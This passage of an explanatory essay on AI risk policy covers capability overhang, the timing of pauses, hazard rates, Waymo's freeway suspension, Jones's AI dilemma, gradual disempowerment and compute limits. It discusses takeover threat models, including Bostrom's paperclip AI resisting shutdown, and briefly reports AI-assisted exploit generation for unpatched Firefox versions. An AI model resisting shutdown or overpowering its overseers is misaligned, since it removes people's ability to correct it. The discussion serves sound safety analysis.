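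The delay between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users can be the weak point. Firefox's developers published fixes before users received them, and researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to work out from the fixes how to attack the unprotected versions. They produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Shortening the delay would protect users from this kind of attack, whichever model the attackers have.

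Pilz and colleagues expect the strategy to work best where defenders have much better models than attackers and where defence is about as easy as attack. They note that companies may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that an AI system protecting a hospital's network might need permission to act without waiting for a person. Because governments need to know what is coming, the researchers also suggest requiring leading developers to share information about dangerous abilities early. A voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reported that it did not appear to cover open models.

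With a lag of five months, waiting three months to begin uses up more than half of the time available. Starting late still helps with software, because a fix works even after attackers have the model, but they can do damage until the fix is in place. Each new capability starts another period of preparation.

Biological threats require defences that don't depend on having the better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling certain laboratory equipment, which could stop people from making a pathogen even if the knowledge is widely available. Governments can introduce these controls before any model has the relevant ability, and they would still work after the weights had spread.

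## Does slowing AI build up unused capability?

If governments stop developers from training more capable AI models, engineers can still improve chips and methods. Developers could then use these to build much more capable models than they have built, and AI researchers call this gap a capability overhang. Once the limit ends, developers may close the gap all at once.

A capability overhang accumulates, and a pause can make it large. But it grows when people restrain AI, while carbon dioxide builds up when they keep emitting it. The overhang is therefore a reason to avoid some slowdowns, especially short ones that end abruptly, but not a reason to delay safeguards. For example, a company can secure its models' weights early without creating an overhang, as long as it keeps training.

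### How a pause opens a gap

Suppose every developer agrees not to train a more capable model for a year. During that year the number of chips a company can use doubles, and its researchers find methods that get the same result from a third of the calculation. When the pause ends, the company can train a model that would have taken six times as much compute a year earlier (2 × 3). A longer pause compounds the gap:

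gap after t years = (yearly growth in usable chips × yearly gain in efficiency)ᵗ

The gap is 36-fold after two years and 216-fold after three. Without the pause, the company would have made the same gains in steps, giving people time to get used to each one.

The sixfold gap is in "effective compute", meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. It doesn't make the next model six times as capable.

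Growth in chips is fairly well measured. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected similar growth in 2026.

Estimates of the gain from better methods differ far more. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts it at 1.6-fold a year if training data and model size stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold from the falling price of running open models, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho also counts better data and the later stages of training. His best guess is tenfold,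 and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability.

| Basis | Chips, yearly growth | Methods, yearly gain | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| Fixed spending on chips, lowest estimate for methods | 1.49 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
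| Trend in chip sales, *The Price of Progress* | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 56 |
| Growth of the chip stock in 2025, Ho's best guess | 3 | 10 | 30 | 900 |
| Growth of the chip stock in 2025, MIRI's estimate | 3 | 60 | 180 | 32,400 |

The last row is probably too high for this purpose. MIRI's figure reflects how few resources a follower needs to match an existing model, sometimes through distillation, and is weaker evidence of how far a leader could go beyond it.

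For comparison, the compute used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With methods improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold in an ordinary year, so a 7.5-fold gap equals about nine months of ordinary progress. The gap is less than a year's progress because some of the ordinary growth has come from leading developers training for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips, and the calculation assumes they wouldn't immediately catch up on either.

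The size of the gap also depends on what is limited. The example holds capability fixed, so new chips and new methods both go unused. If governments capped only the compute in each training run, developers could still use better methods immediately. Their models would keep improving and only the new chips would go unused, so the gap after a year would be twofold instead of sixfold.

Some methods also work better in larger training runs. Ho describes an experiment in which a modern design, the Transformer, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. Under a cap on training, part of the gain from such methods would not appear until the cap ended, which would make the jump in capability bigger. But researchers might not discover methods that work only at a scale they can't test.

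Developers could meanwhile use their existing models to search for better methods. METR (2026), which tests AI models, notes many credible claims that AI already speeds up this research, but finds it hard to tell by how much.

### Abilities that people don't yet use

People also use "capability overhang" to mean the things existing models can already do but hardly anyone uses them for. For instance, a model may be able to summarise patient records well years before most hospitals connect one to their systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes the economy only as companies turn its abilities into products and people adopt them, and that each stage has different limits on how fast it can happen.

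This backlog may be very large. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, includes the prediction that AI frozen at today's abilities would still bring a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years.

A pause gives hospitals time to learn to use more of what existing models can do, which shrinks the backlog of unused abilities. Meanwhile, the gap between existing models and the ones developers could train keeps growing, and only that gap can produce a sudden jump in what the best model can do.

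### More chips, more copies

Chips can also accumulate when nobody is slowing AI development. Training a model ties up many chips for months, and the developer can then use them to run copies of it. So if researchers work out how to build a dangerous system only after the world has a huge number of chips, developers could run many copies of the first one from the start.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each copy of a dangerous system needed ten of those chips, OpenAI could have run 170,000 copies. Its computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so after two more years at that rate OpenAI could run 2.7 million copies.

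This is an argument for encountering a dangerous AI system early, while chips are still scarce. It applies to slow progress from any cause, whether a treaty or a hard scientific problem. A pause that stops training but lets chip production continue makes the buildup worse.

Few of these chips are idle, though. Supply was tight in 2026, and the price of renting chips rose by about 30%, so a developer who suddenly wanted millions more would have to outbid other users. But much of the world's AI computing power could be bid for, since the five leading developers with the most chips probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025.

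Danger may not grow in proportion to the number of copies either. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, argues that what even millions of AI researchers could achieve is limited by how well they can divide up the work and combine the results.

### Why a short, early pause may gain nothing

The timing of a pause matters because preparation is more useful at some stages than others. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026), Felipe Calero uses the term "critical window" for the range of capabilities just before the real danger begins, where preparation achieves the most. In that window, researchers trying to make AI systems behave as people intend could experiment on models close to the ones they worry about, and get more help from those models. For unemployment, the window might open when the first workers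 lose their jobs and politicians have the public support to respond. Calero is not sure that slowing AI is or ever will be a good idea, but wants governments to know how to do it well if they need to.

Suppose the effective compute available to developers grows sixfold a year and the critical window covers a 36-fold range. With no limit, developers pass through the window in two years. Suppose also that they catch up completely and immediately whenever a limit ends.

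| Policy | Years in the window | Gap when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 | None |
| One-year pause that ends well before the window | 2 | 6-fold |
| One-year pause just before the window | 1 | 6-fold |
| Three-year pause, starting halfway through the window | 4 | 216-fold |
| Ceiling that rises 2.45-fold a year throughout the window | 4 | 36-fold |

The early pause gains nothing, because developers are back on their old path before the window opens. The pause just before the window does harm, because when it ends, developers catch up and immediately jump halfway through the window. The rising ceiling and the long pause both double the time for preparation, but the long pause leaves a gap six times as large as the rising ceiling does.

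Calero acknowledges that real catch-up would be slower and less complete than this. An early pause would then delay the critical window somewhat, and if the pause came early enough, the faster growth that followed would subside before the window opened. No one knows exactly where a critical window begins, so a pause is easy to mistime. This is a large part of Calero's case for limits that officials can tighten or relax as evidence comes in.

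When developers hold AI at a nearly dangerous level of capability, the extra time is useful only if people work during it. The delay also gives thieves longer to steal the model weights and other developers longer to catch up.

### Why a larger gap makes a limit harder to enforce

Even the rising ceiling in the example leaves a 36-fold gap at the end. Calero points out that as the gap grows, reaching the ceiling gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it. The reward for exceeding it also grows, because a developer who cheats can make a larger jump.

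If methods improve threefold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing every year, a training run that costs $100 million at the start of a pause would cost about $1.1 million three years later. Inspectors who began by watching a handful of companies would then have to watch thousands.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, made a similar calculation in a March 2026 essay. He used an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. On that estimate, if the leader paused, a rival with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years.

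The estimate he used has a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the rival with a tenth of the compute could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take one year. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people would work on them and they would have less compute for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed up the improvement again.

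### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Carlsmith counts overhangs, or built-up progress, as a downside of restraint because that progress could reach a society that hasn't adapted to it. He still wants governments and companies to build the ability to slow AI down, which he calls "building the brakes", mainly because safety research takes time. If there are realistic cases in which AI would kill or disempower everyone without a slowdown, people need to be able to slow it down.

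Carlsmith also estimates how long waiting would be worthwhile in an ideal world where everyone kept to the limit. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity or its long-term prospects. If safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would end both risks, another year of waiting would be worth it if it reduced the risk of losing control of AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve each year for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

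The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for less delay in 2026, considering only the interests of people alive today. On that basis, he concluded that a slowdown of more than a few years is generally too long, because many of these people would die waiting.

Carlsmith also disputes the idea that rivals will always race. Suppose a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country has reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and the country may well prefer to wait. The outcome can therefore depend on what each side expects the other to do. The example requires both governments to believe numbers like these, and a government that thinks the danger is small will race whatever its rival does.

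In practice, he thinks a large coalition of countries could use control over chips to prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, tightening the limits as methods improve. He is much more doubtful that this could work for decades. A secret research project is harder to find than a data centre, and the surveillance needed to rule one out would be frightening in itself. He also worries about power concentrating in whoever enforces the limits, and about democracies losing their lead to authoritarian governments.

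He warns against picturing one long pause after which the race resumes as before. Like Calero, he prefers limits that continue as AI advances. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new stage, so the limits would never all be lifted at once.

### Could a pause stop chips and methods too?

Unused capability builds up only while chips or methods keep improving. Nora Belrose, quoted in PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, warned that if chips' performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, ten years would bring a 54-fold improvement.

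PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, replies that the pause should also cover the relevant research on chips and methods, and should not end until people know how to build safe AI. If such a pause worked, little unused capability would accumulate, and developers who did catch up would do so safely.

But this requires governments to control far more than a few large training runs. PauseAI itself expects limits on methods to be harder to enforce than limits on chips. Calero asks readers to imagine the economic consequences of stopping new chip factories, or the politics of restricting what academics and start-ups may study. A broader pause is therefore a good answer to the overhang argument in principle, but it is less likely than a narrower one to happen or to last.

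A pause might also slow the growth of inputs even without banning them. If developers can't sell better models, they earn less and have less reason to buy chips, which leaves chipmakers with less money to improve their chips. Calero calls this "overhang decay" and expects it to matter more in a slowdown of about five years than in a six-month pause. Large data centres take about two years to build, so many already under construction would still open during a short pause.

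The size of this effect depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from the developers under the limit. Companies also use AI chips to choose advertisements, recommend videos and run open-weight models, and a limit on training the most advanced models would leave most of that demand in place. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the rest of the industry. If they come to use most of the world's AI chips, limiting them would do more to slow progress in chips.

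Progress in methods may also depend on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that it does, and concludes that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast. A pause on large training runs alone might not slow progress in methods. Calero cites an estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of one company's research compute in one year, so researchers would still have plenty for experiments.

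### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of various technologies and from 21 case studies of technical progress. He was looking for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. He counted a case as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the catch-up came from inputs that had improved during the pause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

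He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't rise significantly again until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers could put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years. It still didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. Record attempts also had little funding, so engineers might have adopted the jet engine sooner in a more important technology.

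Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, with a pause and then a full return to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together. Alcohol in the United States was a promising case because industry in general had progressed during the 13 years of Prohibition, which ended in 1933. But Heninger couldn't find suitable production cost figures, and people drank less after Prohibition than before it. A later comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* on the forum LessWrong describes the growth of the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case that doesn't change the conclusion.

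Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) in 1974, for example, and strict guidelines replaced the ban after a conference the following year. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may be slow to return. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs also improve more slowly.

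He draws a comparison with nuclear power, which was getting steadily cheaper in the United States in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates say looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They don't claim costs would drop straight to where the old trend would have taken them by now, about a million times cheaper.

This is useful evidence against treating a full jump as the default, but weaker evidence about what would happen if governments completely lifted an AI pause. Few technologies have been paused from outside and then fully released, so a search would have found few overhangs even if one followed every such release. AI may also differ from most of the technologies in the database. One reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in other fields usually depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend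 mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

### Using the time

A slowdown can still be worth having if developers catch up afterwards, because safety research done in the meantime doesn't disappear when the limit ends. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One participant in an online discussion of the plan, *AI 2040 Plan A*, says the project expects the treaty behind it to fall apart eventually, and so favours slowing AI only to the extent that this lets research on controlling AI outpace research on making it more capable.

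Some of that research needs capabilities to keep advancing. Calero expects researchers to run out of useful things to learn from models at a fixed capability level, and work on those models may not apply to much stronger ones. Thirteen years of sixfold annual growth would also, in theory, let developers build with 13 billion times as much effective compute. Growth would almost certainly slow long before then, and a limit that lasted until growth slowed could end without a jump in capability.

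Calero accepts that a full pause could be better than a rising ceiling if harm appears suddenly at some level of capability, without warning. A pause could also be better if researchers learn little more from models close to the danger than from earlier ones, since there is then less to gain by moving closer, or if preparation takes so long that only a complete stop would leave enough time for it.

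## Which AI risks depend on what is being done now?

A faulty AI service can't make new mistakes once the company withdraws it. Some AI risks likewise last only while people run the system that causes them. Others continue afterward, because people can still misuse models they have already downloaded. An AI takeover might cause no harm until someone builds a sufficiently capable system, but it might then be impossible to correct the mistake. Delay can be harmful in all of these cases because many safeguards take years to build.

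### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in a given period, if none has happened before it. If an activity has a constant hazard rate h per year, then

chance of a catastrophe within n years = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

An activity with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 9.6% chance of causing one over ten years. If no catastrophe has happened by then and people stop the activity, the risk drops to zero, because the ten earlier years do not make the eleventh more dangerous.

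Suppose developers publish one dangerous model a year for ten years. Each model carries a 0.1% chance per year that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can recall the copies. The total annual risk starts at 0.1%, climbs to about 1% in the tenth year and stays there after publication stops.

| | Activity with a 1% yearly hazard | Ten published models, 0.1% a year each |
|---|---|---|
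| Chance of catastrophe in the first ten years | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Yearly hazard after people stop | 0 | about 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe in the next fifty years | 0 | 39% |

If defences never improve, the published models look safer for the first ten years but are far more dangerous over sixty. If defenders instead cut the remaining hazard by a fifth every year, there is only about a 4% chance that a catastrophe ever happens after publication stops.

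A risk can accumulate in two senses. Someone who crosses a busy road every day is more likely to have been hit after ten years than after one, but the earlier crossings don't make tomorrow's more dangerous. A risk accumulates as carbon dioxide does only if past activity raises the future hazard rate. Stopping the activity in the table five years late adds a 4.9% chance of catastrophe during those years and no risk afterwards. By contrast, publishing models for five more years raises the yearly hazard to about 1.5% for as long as the copies remain dangerous.

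### Driverless cars on freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo robotaxis entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways.

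Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The pause removed the risk of these cars driving into a road crew on a freeway, because a year of past trips had left no danger behind on the road.

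The pause ended the exposure but didn't fix the fault, and a flow risk can return at full strength when the activity resumes. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, then gradually resumed them from late July after making changes. According to the department, the cars kept entering construction zones.

Stopping an activity can expose people to other risks. Waymo says that over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so a passenger who switches to an ordinary taxi may be in more danger. But that average doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. A hazard rate measured on last year's version may not apply to this year's.

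### Which other risks can people switch off?

The same question can be asked of other AI systems:

| Risk | How people can stop it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a model that the developer hosts | The developer repairs or withdraws the model | Wrong records, faulty code and decisions based on its answers |
| Misuse through a hosted service | The company bans the user or closes the service | Anything the user has saved, such as a malicious program |
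| Misuse of a downloaded model | Nobody can recall it, though better defences can limit the harm | Working copies of the model |

Even a hosted AI model can cause damage that remains after the model is fixed, and the damage accumulates the longer a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a hosted model misreads blood tests for a group of hospitals. The developer can stop the misreadings the same afternoon by switching back to an older version, but some wrong results may already be in patients' records, and doctors or other programs may be relying on them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how errors in one AI system's output can grow as other systems build on it.

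An off switch is also of little use if people can't manage without the system. A Waymo passenger can get there another way, but a hospital that no longer employs anyone to read blood tests by hand may have to keep using a model it knows is faulty until it is fixed.

### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of global catastrophic risk by how time affects them. *State vs. step risk*, an online reference entry, summarises the distinction. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and the total risk grows the longer that situation lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect it. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

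There is a general reason to reduce a state risk as soon as possible, because every year of exposure adds to it. For a step risk, there is no general presumption for or against postponing the step. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. The risk depends on how well people have prepared by the time they take the step, so a slowdown helps only if it improves their preparation.

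A threshold risk is an extreme case. A weak misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, may do some damage before people correct it or switch it off. A much more capable one might be able to stop them. Bostrom's example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which resists being switched off because it would make fewer paperclips. If such a system could overpower everyone who tried to stop it, the harm would be total and no later safeguard would help.

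Suppose an AI catastrophe becomes possible at a capability level of 100. Going from 50 to 60 does no harm of this kind, but going from 99 to 100 may do all of it. Warming, by contrast, rises by about the same amount with each tonne of carbon dioxide, so people feel some of the damage early and can measure how it grows. A threshold gives much less warning, and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the next, more capable system will be safe.

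In one online debate, a critic of calls for an immediate AI pause pointed out that hardly anyone in the environmental movement wants to halt all industry immediately. The critic also thought that demanding a pause now would damage the campaigners' reputation if the danger turned out to be further away. A supporter of the pause replied that the mere existence of a misaligned superintelligence would be equivalent to a catastrophic amount of carbon dioxide staying in the air for a catastrophic length of time. On this view, AI development has to stop at once even though industry doesn't, because factories can emit for years before carbon dioxide reaches such a level.

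The comparison is reasonable if such a system would certainly be catastrophic, since no number of them would be safe to build. But it doesn't show how close developers are to building one. If developers knew the threshold was twenty years away, they could keep building more capable models for most of that time without risk of crossing it, but they couldn't if it might be only a year away.

A threshold risk with an uncertain date resembles a flow risk until the threshold is crossed. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone builds a system capable of taking over, and a 20% chance that it then does so. Until someone builds one, the hazard rate is 1% a year (5% × 20%). Developers could bring that rate to zero by stopping before then, but after a takeover they would no longer have that choice.

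### Facing the risk once or every year

In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the economic growth that AI might bring with the risk that it kills everyone, and considers when society should continue with AI and when it should stop. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), he builds one model in which the risk grows with each year of use and another in which people face it only once.

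In the yearly model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off. He also simplifies by letting all the growth and risk arrive at once, so the number of years really measures how heavily society uses AI. It should continue as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Here the value of a year of life is a multiple of a person's annual consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the multiple is about 6. At a 1% risk, the left side is 6%, and using AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI when the multiple reaches 10. At a 2% risk, the left side is already 12%, so they should never start.

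How long society should use AI depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, which is higher when extra money loses value faster as people get richer. If the elasticity is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people would be 57% richer and would have faced a 4% risk of extinction.

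In the one-time model, AI either kills everyone as soon as society adopts it or never does. Adopting it is worthwhile if

risk of extinction < 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

The table compares the total risk society should accept in the two models. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Elasticity of marginal utility | Yearly risk of 1% | One-time risk | One-time risk, with longer lives |
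|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-time model) | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If lives do not get longer, the acceptable total risk is nearly the same whether the risk comes yearly or all at once. But the timing determines when people can still reduce it. If they face a risk every year, they can start using AI, learn from it, and then stop or add safeguards that lower the risk in later years. If they face the risk only once, they have to reduce it before adopting AI. Jones notes that in this case it may be best to postpone using AI until people can make it safer.

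If extra money loses value quickly, faster growth does little to justify a larger extinction risk. With an elasticity of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a one-time risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they add years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

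### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

A catastrophe might also come without any single dangerous system. Kasirzadeh calls a sudden AI takeover a "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes its irreversible collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

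Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and widespread unemployment have left people distrustful and economies unstable. A cyberattack carried out with AI then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this case, damage to society's ability to cope accumulates, but people can repair it, unlike the warming from carbon dioxide. Suppose AI causes 10 units of such damage a year and institutions repair a quarter of the existing damage each year. In the stock equation, the damage levels off at 40 units, so a society that would collapse at 60 is safe. But if the damage also weakens the institutions, so that they repair only a tenth of it each year, the total rises from 40 and passes 60 in the fourth year, even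 though AI still causes only 10 units a year.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is weaker evidence that people couldn't recover from one. She accepts that researchers still need to develop and test models of these feedbacks, and to find early signs that a society is nearing collapse.

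*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government. These systems serve people fairly well at present, partly because they can't function without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, people lose most of their bargaining power. This could happen without any AI system planning a takeover, because each company has reason to replace its staff when its competitors do.

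Trying to fix one part of the problem may make another part worse. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. Workers may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the shift to AI and makes it harder to reverse.

By the stopping test, gradual disempowerment starts like a flow and becomes more like a stock. If people switched off the AI systems after two years, experienced workers could take their jobs back. After thirty years, few people might still know how to do those jobs, and switching off AI could leave hospitals and power grids with no one to run them. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible". They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they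 expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, since countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't.

Better-behaved models would not be enough to prevent people from losing influence, because this could happen even if every model followed its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore places much of the risk management beyond AI developers, in how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs.

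Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, fight back and change course. In terms of the stock equation, his objection is that they leave out the decay. He still expects AI to provoke major social conflict, and argues that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can start the panic that ruins it.

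California's treatment of Waymo is a small example of the opposition Jedlička has in mind. Officials stopped a company's activity six days after its cars entered the closure. But this was an easy case, because few people depend on driverless freeway rides. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which might otherwise restrain them. To find out whether this is happening, they propose measuring AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A steady rise in both despite public opposition would count against Jedlička's objection.

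### Safeguards that take years to build

The stopping test assumes that people can act when they choose to. Switching off a hosted model takes minutes, but training inspectors, negotiating a treaty or working out how to make a very capable system safe can take years. A safeguard's lead time is the time between starting work on it and having it ready.

Suppose an activity has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, people depend on it too much to stop, and a safeguard that removes the risk takes four years to build. If they start building it when the danger appears, they face a 3.9% chance of catastrophe before it is ready. If they wait three years first, the chance is 6.8%. If they start four years before the danger appears, they avoid the risk entirely. Progress on the safeguard accumulates even though the danger doesn't, so delay leaves less of the safeguard finished when it is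 needed.

If the date of a threshold risk were known, people could safely delay work on a safeguard until there was just enough time left to finish it. If the date were ten years away and the safeguard took four years, they could wait six years. But nobody knows the date. Suppose a system capable of taking over is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the safeguard isn't ready and a 5% chance if it is.

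| Work on the safeguard starts | Safeguard ready in | Chance that the system arrives first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 years | 40% | 11% |
| In 1 year | 5 years | 50% | 12.5% |
| In 3 years | 7 years | 70% | 15.5% |
| In 6 years | 10 years | 100% | 20% |

Each year of delay adds 1.5 percentage points until the sixth year, after which the safeguard comes too late to help. Nothing visible happens during those six years, so the delay would seem harmless.

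A slowdown can provide some of the time needed. An online extension of Jones's model, also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, assumes that the yearly risk from AI falls by about 10% for each year society delays using it and works on safety. A 1% yearly risk would drop to 0.6% after five years and 0.27% after thirteen. Ten years of use would then carry a total risk of 5.8% or 2.7%, compared with 9.6% without a delay. Nobody knows how fast safety research would lower the risk. The post's table of the best pause lengths also contained a coding error, which its author reported in August 2025.

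The longer the lead time, the more a society has to spend before it knows how serious the danger is. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if people value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even if people give no weight to future generations.

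Some of that money would go to waste if the danger turned out to be small or researchers prepared for the wrong kind of system. That is a stronger reason to start with safeguards useful against several dangers, such as better computer security and trained inspectors, than to wait for proof. Clear evidence of a threshold risk may arrive too late for new work to help.

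## Could AI development have a budget like carbon's?

Governments could limit AI development, but nobody can calculate a total budget for it as climate scientists do for carbon dioxide. Training compute, the most likely unit, is fairly easy to count. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and the danger depends on what developers use that compute for. The limits proposed in 2026 therefore mostly concern the size of models or the speed of research.

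A carbon budget depends on four conditions:

1. People can count emissions in one unit, the tonne.
2. A tonne does the same harm wherever people emit it.
3. The link between total emissions and warming is fairly stable.
4. Governments have agreed on a limit.

Compute comes close to meeting the first condition and fails the other three.

### Counting compute

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Training a leading model takes roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

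The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things for inspectors to check, partly because the most advanced AI needs it. Governments could track chip shipments or require chips to have built-in controls.

Counting compute is harder when a rule depends on what the chips are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours and the purpose. Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error around 6%.

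That would be about as precise as carbon accounting, since the Global Carbon Project's uncertainty for total emissions in 2025 is ±7.5%. But the 6% is an estimate for a system nobody has built.

### Why a FLOP is not like a tonne

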